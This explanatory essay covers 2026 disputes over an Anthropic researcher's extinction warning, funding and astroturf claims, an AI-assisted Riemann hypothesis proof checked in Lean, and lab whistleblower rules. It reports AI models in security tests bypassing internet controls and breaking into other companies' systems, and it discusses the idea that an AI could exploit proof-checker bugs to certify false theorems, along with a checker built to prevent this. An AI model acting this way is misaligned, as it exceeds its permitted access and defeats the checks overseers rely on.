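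Elon Musk wrote that the affair looked staged and that somebody had long been preparing the ground for a "psy op (for lack of a better term)". Tim Sweeney, who runs the games company Epic, called the posts and the reactions choreographed. *Forbes* found that neither man had offered proof, although Musk owns X and could have had its staff check whether fake accounts had spread the thread. He also owns xAI, which competes with Anthropic and OpenAI.

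Sacks's better question was what Coxon had actually brought forward. *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter article by Amuse on X that sides with Sacks, argues that Coxon offered a forecast and the press treated it as a disclosure. Sacks also suggested that Coxon might have joined Anthropic already planning to leave, which nobody has shown. His call for Anthropic to postpone its share offering until the claims had been investigated makes sense whatever one thinks of Coxon. If Anthropic's staff believe their product has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, investors should know, and if the staff don't believe it, Hubinger's post misled the public.

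Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, gave the most balanced early account in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026). He thinks Coxon meant what he wrote, and says that researchers who knew Coxon and his plans vouched for him. He suspects that Coxon told safety groups his plan in advance and asked them to share the thread, which Lambert calls normal practice and "an opportunistic media coordination". He thinks nobody involved expected it to spread so widely. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company that summer, and AI had made breakthroughs in mathematics, so people outside the industry were already paying attention.

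### Four replies to the warning itself

Marcus thought Coxon's timing was exaggerated but his picture of the labs was plausible. He called the thinking inside the labs "transparently self-indulgent and dangerous". Josh Marshall, who quoted this assessment in Talking Points Memo, agreed with Marcus that most insiders who predict extinction know little about the fields in which they imagine it starting, such as biology. He also mocked estimates of the probability of extinction as late-night student talk, because nobody has a method for assigning one. But he warned left-leaning readers against dismissing the whole affair as industry propaganda, since the developers were describing systems that often did things their developers had not intended.

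Lambert, who is closer to the labs, made a related argument. He thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but takes AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure seriously. He describes a "religious energy" at the labs, especially Anthropic, which he thinks distorts what people there believe about progress. In his account, those researchers trust their next forecast because they bet on deep learning early and have been right repeatedly. That forecast relies on recursive self-improvement. Lambert expects the returns from such improvement to shrink, because people must still choose what to build and divide up the computing power, and because models remain weak at intuition and creativity. His view of the labs' culture comes from conversations with friends and acquaintances, so it is hard to check.

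Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, accepted much of the evidence but rejected the conclusion. During a security test in July, OpenAI's models had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kapoor called the companies reckless. He said on NBC that in another industry, such an event would have led to serious investigations, dismissals and perhaps prison. He wants mandatory transparency, and legal liability when an agent causes harm. To guard against engineered viruses, he would control DNA synthesis, which would also stop terrorists who had no AI. He said people could support such rules without believing that AI will kill them.

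Joe Benton, who appeared on the same programme, said that ordinary regulation would be great but that progress might go too fast for society to organise in time. Benton had led a safety research team at Anthropic before moving to METR, the evaluation nonprofit. He announced the move on 2 September, six days before Coxon's thread, and said Anthropic had been great to him. Josh Engels had also moved to METR, from Google DeepMind. Neither could have been reacting to Coxon, and Benton had no quarrel with his old employer, which makes them harder to dismiss as disgruntled.

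Benton said the industry's incentives make it extremely hard even for people who care about the risk to put safety first. He had watched Anthropic begin to automate its own research, and feared that this could make already dizzying progress uncontrollable. He also said that companies disclose information about these risks only voluntarily, a claim that overlooks SB 53. Engels answered viewers who wondered why nobody could simply pull the plug. Copies of the models run on clusters of chips around the world, and no central switch turns them all off. Benton added that if hospitals and power grids come to depend on AI, switching it off will be extremely disruptive.

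Their new employer, METR, was also part of the dispute. Sacks told the labs to "stop pretending METR is independent when it is intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Benton's career is an example of the overlap. But few people outside the labs know how to test a frontier model, so any competent evaluator will employ some former lab staff. The sensible precautions are the ones auditors use, such as disclosing ties and publishing methods.

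Security specialists saw a familiar problem in the same July incident. Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, quotes Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits, who said that the incidents so far "have generally been security incidents". He admitted that alignment looks much harder than his own work and would not predict the future, but he thought better security was a more attainable place to start. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne was less reassuring. She said that defenders developed their methods against people, who have to sleep, and that ten thousand agents working together will eventually find a way in.

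Anthropic's explanation of its own incidents moved closer to the view of those raising warnings. In July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet, and it blamed its operations more than the models' alignment. In September, after finding a fourth case, it concluded that biased reasoning and recklessness had led the models to use that access. Cutting off the access would have prevented all four cases, so Dinaburg's advice still holds. He and Hubinger disagree about whether it will be enough for a model that actively looks for ways out.

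Infobae notes that Musk, Sweeney and Kapoor did not deny that the July break-in had happened. They were arguing about who had told the public, why, and with what conclusion.

### Two ways of following the money

Parker Thayer published his analysis on X on 9 September, the day after Coxon's thread. He called the thread the start of a "VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI "into oblivion". Thayer is an investigative researcher at the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that examines the funding of nonprofits. The Dossier's *Astroturf operations targeting the American right* describes his earlier work on activists whom he accuses of passing off money from worried Silicon Valley donors as grassroots conservatism.

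Thayer selected the accounts that had reposted Coxon first. Three people reposted within fifteen minutes: Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*. All three work for groups that warn about AI. The fourteenth person to repost, Max Nadeau, worked at Coefficient Giving, which distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) adds that another Moskovitz foundation had given Coxon a $20,000 scholarship in 2022.

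Thayer then traced the grants. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, were both early investors in Anthropic and give heavily to groups concerned with AI risk. The newsletter Amuse on X, which gives the fullest version of the argument, lists 2025 grants recommended by Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, including $516,000 for Encode AI, more than $2 million for Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project and $1.635 million for the AI Policy Institute. Wildeford works for the AI Policy Network, and the newsletter does not explain how the institute and the network are connected.

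The overlap in funding is real, and the people who benefit from it ought to mention it when they present themselves as independent. But Tallinn's two kinds of spending have an obvious innocent explanation. A rich man who fears AI might fund campaigns about it and also invest in the company that seemed most careful, hoping to steer it. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) attributes roughly that reasoning to both investors. A capture scheme would produce the same payments, so the payments are not evidence for one explanation over the other.

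The speed of the early reposts is weak evidence of an organised launch for a similar reason. People who follow AI risk for a living are likely to be the first to notice a dramatic resignation over it. Suppose an organised launch would produce these early reposters 90% of the time, and an unplanned one 60% of the time. Someone who initially put the chance of an organised launch at 25% should then raise it only to about 33%. Coxon's own statements about his friends and the *Journal* are much better evidence of planning, but they suggest that he arranged his own publicity, not that Anthropic or its investors arranged it.

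Thayer also sampled 3,500 of the accounts that reposted the thread and found that 76% were foreign, a figure that Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) repeats. Most X users live outside the United States, so a post read around the world would get mostly foreign reposts. Judging whether 76% is unusual would require the same figure for other posts of that size. The Townhall column also says that Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large funding round, whereas Amuse on X says that Tallinn led it and Moskovitz took part.

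The two halves of the accusation do not fit together well, because rules that regulated AI into oblivion would ruin Anthropic rather than protect it from competition. The Townhall column avoids this problem by focusing on audits, which a large company can afford, and by noting that Amodei's proposals left out product liability. It names Meta as the most exposed rival. Meta could easily afford an audit, having made over $60 billion in profit the year before, but it lets people download its models, and nobody can recall or monitor a model after that. A rule that required such control would exclude open models, whatever its author intended. This is the strongest part of the capture argument, and it does not depend on whether the people warning about AI are sincere.

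The newsletter Amuse on X concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post, and that Coxon's scholarship and an earlier fellowship are consistent with either explanation. It says the messages that put Coxon in touch with the *Journal* and with his first three reposters would settle the matter.

Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI industry watchdog, published the opposite analysis on 25 September in the newsletter Model Republic. He studied the people attacking Coxon and others who had given warnings. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) describes using keyword searches and AI tools to collect over 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the backlash. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that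 existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

All nine had existed for a long time, and each rose sharply after Coxon's thread. Johnston traced much of the posting to people connected with the White House, the *All-In* podcast, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and political groups funded by the AI industry, such as Leading the Future. He acknowledged that the people warning about AI also have rich backers, and that some of the busiest critics had no known tie to the industry. A few of those critics were on the left and dismissed the fears as company hype.

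His method has the same gap as Thayer's. Searching for phrases that attack AI safety will find people who attack AI safety, and these will inevitably include industry figures, who have the most to lose from regulation. A spontaneous argument would also produce a sharp rise after a famous post. To show coordination, he would need to compare these accounts with similar people arguing about some other news, or find instructions passing between them. His categories also mix smears with serious positions. For example, Kapoor, who is not part of any industry campaign, also thinks that policy should rely heavily on liability.

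Johnston had stronger evidence from earlier in the year. In June, *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, by Lorenz and Johnston, linked Build American AI, the sister organisation of Leading the Future, to two accounts on X that posed as opponents. One was called "Doomers are dumb". The other, "Jonathan Doomer", claimed to have quit his job to warn people about AI. Both began posting about AI on the same day. In May, after receiving an offer herself, Lorenz had reported in *Wired* that a marketing agency working for the group was offering influencers $5,000 a video to present Chinese AI as a threat.

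An offer of payment, like the email from Coxon's publicists, shows that somebody arranged something, but overlapping donors and a burst of posts do not. Messages that are arranged or paid for can still be true and sincere. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* argues that no fake campaign could get 100 million views in a day, because if one could, the AI industry would have a better image. That is a good reason to doubt that anybody bought the thread's audience, but it gives little evidence about who planned the launch.

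### Congress and the president

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill five days before Coxon resigned. It would ban developing superintelligence, with a 20-year penalty, and pause advanced AI until federal safety rules exist. ControlAI, a London campaign group, advised on the text and wrote a similar British bill. *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London* (2026), a hostile newsletter article, identifies Tallinn as the group's only publicly named funder. Its author first wrote that ControlAI had drafted both bills, and corrected this in November.

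Sanders cited Coxon on the morning of 9 September and later invited senators to a private briefing on the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. Thayer found the timing "fortuitous". Sacks said he did not think Sanders had planned any of it, and the dates support him, because Sanders already had a bill ready and could quote a famous warning without a plot. The bill is also an odd one for Anthropic to want. A pause might preserve its lead over smaller rivals, but the company had lost at least $10 billion by the end of 2025 and depends on growth to earn it back.

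Within days, dozens of members of Congress called for action. Most were Democrats, though Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who usually opposes regulation, called the risk "scary as hell", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Polling by Blue Rose Research suggested that the public's attention to AI had grown more in a week than in the year before.

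On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that the leading labs slow down together and give desks, access badges and company laptops to outside evaluators such as METR. Because an agreement between competitors to slow down may break antitrust law, he wanted the government to mediate the talks or at least permit them. Altman committed OpenAI to the same arrangement within a day. Musk also endorsed pacing, which is hard to reconcile with his view that the alarm was a psychological operation. More than 1,000 lab employees had supported the idea in July, two months before Coxon became publicly known.

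Sacks replied that the labs wanted permission to form a cartel. Some people with no sympathy for Sacks shared part of his worry. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) called President Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, and warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed a broad slowdown.

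Trump wrote that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX". The White House reposted a Pentagon account's message that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism". On 29 September the president met technology executives and said the country must not lose its lead over China. The same day, in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026), Marcus said it was not enough for companies to regulate themselves.

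In a clip that Freedom Bunker reproduced on December 1, Sacks said his biggest worry was a company training a superintelligence to think of itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions. He called this a recipe for Frankenstein and accused Anthropic of doing it with Claude. Unlike Hubinger, who blames an unsolved technical problem, Sacks blames the company's choices, but both describe an AI that no longer does what people tell it.

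## November 2026: the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a refutation that failed

Coxon's warning in September had given outsiders almost nothing to check. Ten weeks later another Anthropic employee, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Anyone with enough computing power could test the proof.

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis, which concerns where prime numbers fall among the whole numbers. In its simplest form, it is the claim that a standard formula for the number of primes up to n is never wrong by much more than √n.

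For the first trillion whole numbers, the formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes and is off by 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026). The square root of a trillion is a million, so the error is well within the limit. Computers can count primes only up to some finite number, and the hypothesis extends the guarantee to every larger number.

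The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, suggests imagining that each whole number x has a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, independently of the others. The number of primes among the first trillion whole numbers would then typically differ from its expected value by about 190,000. The actual number of primes differs from that value by less.

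Mathematicians usually state the hypothesis in an equivalent form: apart from some well-understood exceptions, the points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero all lie on one line in the plane of complex numbers. In October 2026, AI had proved that none of these points lies more than 3/8 from the line, improving on the old limit of 1/2. Aaronson thinks this weaker result already had most of the hypothesis's consequences for number theory.

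On Friday 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note on his personal website, along with 17 million lines of Lean. He published no readable version of the argument. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts.

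Claude proposed that the chain have √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X, so a sum up to a million needs about a thousand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reprints Alpöge's prediction that this one line will make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Alpöge wrote that he had guided the work to the right setting, but that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The work took them about six weeks.

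### What the Lean checks established

Reading the proof at one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take a person about sixteen years. A computer can check it in hours, but a machine-written proof first needs tests to confirm that its author hasn't defined "Riemann hypothesis" to mean something easier, added an extra assumption or left a step unfinished. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, had set out these tests eight days earlier. It had also warned that nobody had systematically applied them to the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October, about 45% of which came with some Lean code.

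On 21 November the volunteers and developers who maintain Lean and its shared library of mathematics, Mathlib, announced that Alpöge's proof had passed all four tests. Their announcement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), explains each test.

1. The formal statement must be the right one. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which specialists in Lean and number theory had vetted.
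2. The code must compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code must prove that statement and no other. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
4. Every step must be valid. Lean's own checker accepted the proof, and so did several others that different people had written in different programming languages.

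Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public record of the checks. By 22 November, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, all 175,187 modules of the code had compiled, and the main theorems relied only on the three standard axioms. An independent rebuild on a machine with no network connection had reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte exported file exactly.

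The fourth test had worried people most. Lean relies on a small program, the kernel, to check every step, and earlier bugs in the kernel had let through proofs that 0 = 1. Aaronson wrote on 20 November that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such bugs to prove something false, though he saw no sign of it here and bet that the proof would stand. Joachim Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding these bugs in 2026, so he had just written a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. It accepted Alpöge's proof. He adds that he has never seen an AI agent try to cheat Lean this way unless asked to.

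The checks leave very little room for error. Human judgement is still needed only to decide whether Mathlib's statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, and an expert can read that statement in a minute. The checks do not explain why the hypothesis is true. As sunshowers (2026) points out in *When science communicators spread misinformation*, mathematicians used to establish that a proof was valid by understanding it, and systems such as Lean exist to separate checking a proof from understanding it.

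Also on 20 November, Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a manuscript that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. It claimed to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a broader version that Alpöge says his method also covers. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been checking the manuscript for months, and his opinion so far was favourable. *Гипотезу Римана попытались доказать дважды с публикациями в один день* (2026) reports that within eight hours several mathematicians had told Vakil about errors they had found with the help of AI models. Conrad had missed these errors. Vakil then declined to vouch even for Masullo's overall strategy, though Masullo may still repair the proof.

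### The refutation and the people who shared it

On Friday, the day Alpöge released the proof, an X user who writes physics preprints claimed to have found a potentially fatal flaw in it. Doubt was reasonable, since no outside mathematician had yet vouched for the result, but this claim went much further, and the certification the next day contradicted it. On 23 November the same person linked to a preprint and announced that somebody had deciphered the code "and it does not prove Riemann".

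In an account of the affair published on 1 December, the journalist Jesse Singal (2026) found that four accounts, each with between about 170,000 and 264,000 followers, had all reposted the same one of these posts. He thinks the claims appealed to people who believe recent progress in AI is mostly hype, because a botched proof of the most famous problem in mathematics would have been spectacular evidence for their view. He also suspects the claims briefly moved betting markets.

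The announcement of 23 November concerned exactly what the third test had examined two days earlier. To defend the announcement, a critic would have to show that Mathlib's statement is wrong, or that two independent tools made the same mistake in comparing it with Alpöge's theorem. Either fault would be easy to show other Lean users, who could confirm it on their own computers. Singal reports that the experts think everything in the proof has held up.

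Singal writes that Marcus also sided with the refutation and helped to spread it. Yet in the title of his newsletter post of 22 November, Marcus wrote that Alpöge "has solved" the hypothesis, and in the text, more cautiously, that Alpöge "appears" to have done so. Whichever came first, the two positions are hard to reconcile. The post does not mention the refutation, so readers who had come across it through Marcus would not have learned there that it had failed.

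Other sceptics mocked the proof. On 22 November Angela Collier, an astrophysicist and science communicator with a large following, posted a parody of Alpöge's announcement on Bluesky. Its narrator has an AI solve the Riemann hypothesis, does not understand the result and adds, "It's 250,000 pages so you cannot check it." The joke about understanding was fair, but dozens of people had already checked the proof, and sunshowers called the claim that it could not be checked inexcusable for someone whose job is explaining science.

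The page count came from a footnote in Alpöge's note, where he mentioned a machine-generated draft of more than 250,000 pages. He later said on X that the figure was a joke he had not expected people to take literally, and apologised for the confusion. He also admitted that the Lean code "is full of garbage obviously, but compiles", according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. Clumsy code does not make a proof less valid, but it makes the argument harder to extract.

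### Objections to how Alpöge released it

Mathematicians who accepted the proof still had complaints. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal called the four-page note messy and said Alpöge should have explained the proof better before publishing it, according to Omni's *AI-chefen*, which summarises reporting in *Nature*. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto thought the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but pointed out that no human understood it yet.

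Alpöge had conceded in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his description of them, which relied on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". He said he had published only Lean code because posting a huge, unreadable text would be inappropriate. He intends to write the argument up properly.

Granville's objection matters because a proof is useful to mathematicians mainly for its ideas, which they reuse on other problems. By publishing before he had mastered the argument, Alpöge left much of the work of finding those ideas to others. But Aaronson expects that work to take years. If Alpöge had waited, he would have kept the answer from the people best able to help him, and a rival might have published first.

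A group calling itself the Association for Human Mathematics objected more broadly to presenting AI results of this kind as advances in the discipline, and other researchers called this a guild defending its trade. The Clay Mathematics Institute, whose Millennium Prize Problems include the hypothesis, has its own procedure, which requires publication in a recognised outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance among mathematicians. James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields medallist, called the result a historic milestone. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* reports that, before the certification, he had told *The New York Times* he was "98 or 99 percent certain" of it.

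The release date also aroused suspicion. Anthropic's shares had begun trading the day before, on 19 November, and by Friday morning the price was falling towards the $83 at which the company had sold them. Alpöge called the timing "horrible". He said the proof came together late on Sunday 15 November, when he sent Amodei a message that began "Hypothetically" and asked whether he could announce it. He was told that "there was a constraint to respect". He did not explain the constraint, though securities law limits what a company may say while it is selling shares. He wrote that the "obvious cynical view" of the timing was false. Anthropic declined to comment, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

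If Anthropic had wanted the proof to raise as much money as possible, it would have announced it before selling the shares. Good news on Friday could still have helped a falling share price, so the dates do not rule out the cynical view, but the dates have no bearing on whether the proof is correct.

### Deep Blue or a warning sign

In 2025, people argued about whether GPT-5 had solved any of the ten Erdős problems. With the Riemann hypothesis, the public code and the certification settled that question for most people within a day, and the argument moved to what the result meant. Some readers missed the irony in Aaronson's title, but they accepted the proof too, and scolded him for calling a system that had proved the hypothesis a "stochastic parrot".

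Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the achievement "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that an exceptionally talented mathematician had guided the work for months. He thought that current AI could not have done it alone, and argued that if AGI had arrived, nobody would have needed Alpöge.

Marcus is right that Alpöge did much more than type in a request. But the note credits Claude with the decisive step, so the human guidance does not show that Claude merely carried out Alpöge's ideas. Marcus also cited the 250,000 pages as a sign of inelegance, before Alpöge explained the joke. He doubted that the proof was technically innovative, saying that as far as he had heard it introduced no new techniques. But the note Marcus linked to describes a new technique, the long chain of theta lifts, and the Lean community's statement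 refers to "the new ideas in this proof".

Marcus's strongest argument is that medicine, business and robotics have nothing comparable to Lean and Mathlib. Lean can check with certainty whether a step in a proof is valid, and hundreds if not thousands of people had spent years writing Mathlib's two million lines. He therefore compared the proof to the 1997 victory of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue over the world champion Garry Kasparov, which he called an amazing use of brute force that did not carry over to much else.

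The comparison with Deep Blue fits the proof checker better than it fits Claude. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude also writes software and answers questions about law, and Anthropic did not build it for number theory. Marcus has a stronger case when he predicts that results will come much more slowly wherever nobody can check an answer automatically.

Marcus also cited the share price as support, saying that news released "just after the market closed" had barely moved it in after-hours trading. But Aaronson had posted about the proof roughly two and a half hours before American exchanges closed that Friday, so traders had already had time to react. A flat price does fit Marcus's narrower point, which he backs with the journalist Jeremy Kahn's remark that solving the problem does not help anyone negotiate a contract.

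Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, saw the proof as a warning. He wrote that for three decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. After earlier results, a sceptic could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. That objection is much weaker when people chose the problem beforehand. Yudkowsky compared the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, so the stockpile is not deadly yet, but the same process may enrich it to that level.

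The proof came much earlier than forecasters had expected. Just before the announcement, Metaculus users expected a proof in about 2035, and in July they had expected one in the 2040s. In October, Tao had suggested that people and AI together might find one by 2050. Claude itself, when asked, had put the chance of a proof within forty days at 0.05%. These errors show that forecasts of AI in mathematics have been much too cautious, but they are weaker evidence about other fields, where earlier predictions had often been too bold.

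Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, took the proof as a sign that superintelligence was close, and wrote on X that many physicists would consider the atomic bomb simple homework compared with the proof. His comparison is about intellectual difficulty and does not show that the same methods will work on a problem where experiments are slow.

Marcus and Yudkowsky agree on more than their comparisons suggest. Both think the methods work best where software can test the answer. Yudkowsky expects them to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Whether he is right about making better AI depends on how much of AI research can be checked the way a Lean proof can. Some of it can, since a computer can measure a new model's loss automatically. But loss is an imperfect guide to ability, and a training experiment can take weeks and cost millions of dollars.

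## What rules govern who may speak, what counts as evidence and how errors are corrected

Most claims in these disputes concern things that only a lab's staff can see, such as how a model behaved in testing or how quickly the next one is improving, whereas anyone with enough computing power could check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Outsiders depend on what current and former staff are free to tell them, and until May 2024 people who had left OpenAI on its usual terms could say very little.

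### What employees may say

In the middle of that month Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led a team with him, resigned with little explanation. Days later the journalist Kelsey Piper described in Vox the agreement that OpenAI gave departing staff. According to the passage that Willison (2024) reprinted, a non-disparagement clause forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, and they could not acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose shares they had already earned, probably worth millions of dollars.

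The secrecy did as much harm as the ban. Readers can discount a former employee's silence if they know that person signed such a contract. Before Piper's report, they had no reason to do so and could easily have mistaken the silence for contentment.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* sets this reply beside Piper's report. According to IT Brew's *Sam Altman says he's embarrassed OpenAI threatened ex-employees into signing NDAs* (2024), he called himself "genuinely embarrassed" and said he had not known about the practice. Vox then published documents with his signature that gave the company broad power over employees' shares. He may have signed without reading closely, but the threat could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out.

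On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that they would keep their shares whether or not they had signed the agreement. NBC Los Angeles reported that OpenAI also released them from the ban on criticism, unless the company had promised not to criticise them in return. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) says "a majority" of past employees were released, so the ban still applied to some.

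Twelve days later, thirteen current and former lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Dataconomy's *Another day, another AI warning that authorities won't care* (2024). Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed it. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal acts, while much of what worried them was legal. They asked companies to drop contracts that ban criticism about risk and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also wanted staff to be free to speak publicly as long as they protected trade secrets.

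The signatories' most contentious request was that companies not punish employees who publish confidential information after other routes have failed. A company could fairly object that each employee would then decide when those routes had failed. The signatories accepted that staff should start with an internal process once an adequate one existed. Six of the thirteen signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

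California turned part of this into law on 29 September 2025, when Governor Newsom signed SB 53, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the law applies to developers who use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. These companies may not use a contract or policy to stop protected employees from reporting a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) gives the threshold for such a risk as 50 lives or $1 billion in damage. Employees need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but the law protects them even if they turn out to be wrong.

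The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) limits whistleblower protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act, but not to journalists or the public. It would probably not have protected Coxon, who worked on pretraining and announced his warning on X. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed the secure internal channels and the duty to tell staff their rights, but thought the protections fell short.

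Outsiders also have trouble finding out which companies the law covers, because labs seldom publish how much computing they use. In January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to be above the threshold, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

In practice, labs tolerate more than the law requires. Hubinger could write on X that Anthropic had no plan for aligning a superintelligence. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, said there was "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), which quotes him, notes that he was speaking in his personal capacity. Readers can learn from this conventional phrase that the employer has not approved a statement, but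 not what the speaker had to leave out.

Lab employees still tend to save their most detailed criticism until they leave. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch. In October 2026 he resigned and wrote that the companies were not being nearly careful enough, in an essay that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Robinson admitted that such resignations had become "something of a cliché". Two and a half years earlier, an OpenAI employee who published that essay after leaving would have risked losing a large amount of money.

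### OpenAI's subpoenas

Organisations that had never signed anything with OpenAI came under pressure in 2025. Elon Musk, one of its founders, was suing to stop the company from becoming an ordinary for-profit business, and OpenAI used the case to subpoena documents from nonprofits that had criticised it. At least seven received subpoenas, and six of those had no part in the lawsuit, according to Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit*.

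Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, said the company was examining whether newly active critics had coordinated with Musk and who had paid for their campaigns. The question was reasonable, since a court might well care whether one party in a lawsuit was secretly funding a public campaign against the other. But in many of the subpoenas, OpenAI also demanded the names of all the donors a group had ever had and all its documents about OpenAI's restructuring, as The Verge reported in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. OpenAI could have asked about Musk alone. Several of the groups, including Encode and the Midas Project, denied taking any money from him.

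Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project had opposed OpenAI's restructuring in an open letter. He guessed that OpenAI might have wanted to bury his group in paperwork, or to find out whom to buy off, in the weeks before two state attorneys general decided whether to approve the restructuring. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, which had not received a subpoena, told NBC News that the tactic was "100 percent intended to intimidate". Neither man could prove OpenAI's motive, but some groups reported harm regardless of the motive, such as insurers refusing to cover them.

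Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, made one of the sharpest objections to the company's subpoenas of AI regulation advocates. He wrote on X that he might be putting his career at risk by speaking up, but that "this doesn't seem great". The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* quotes him granting that Musk was "certainly out to get us", but he also warned against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". OpenAI had dropped its ban on criticism seventeen months earlier, yet a senior employee still thought that criticizing the company might put his career at risk.

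Marcus wrote that only OpenAI could make him sympathise with Musk. In *OpenAI #15*, Zvi Mowshowitz told him not to take that sympathy too far, because many of Musk's lawsuits against OpenAI had lacked legal merit.

### Who has a stake

Readers have good reason to ask who pays the people in these disputes, although OpenAI went about it badly. Researchers at the labs often own shares in their employer. Independent critics earn money from newsletters, books and talks, and advocacy groups depend on grants, often from a few rich donors. Each of these arrangements can reward people for claiming more than the evidence supports. Marcus's posts on the Apple paper and on GPT-5, both about failure, drew some of his largest audiences.

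Readers seldom find these interests stated beside a claim. Epoch AI took months to disclose that OpenAI had paid for its FrontierMath benchmark. Hoffman did mention his investment when he praised Anthropic, and Mother Jones ended its article on the alarm among safety researchers by disclosing that its parent organisation had sued OpenAI over copyright. The article also mentions that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates OpenAI's models, but few people who see a warning from either of them on X would know that.

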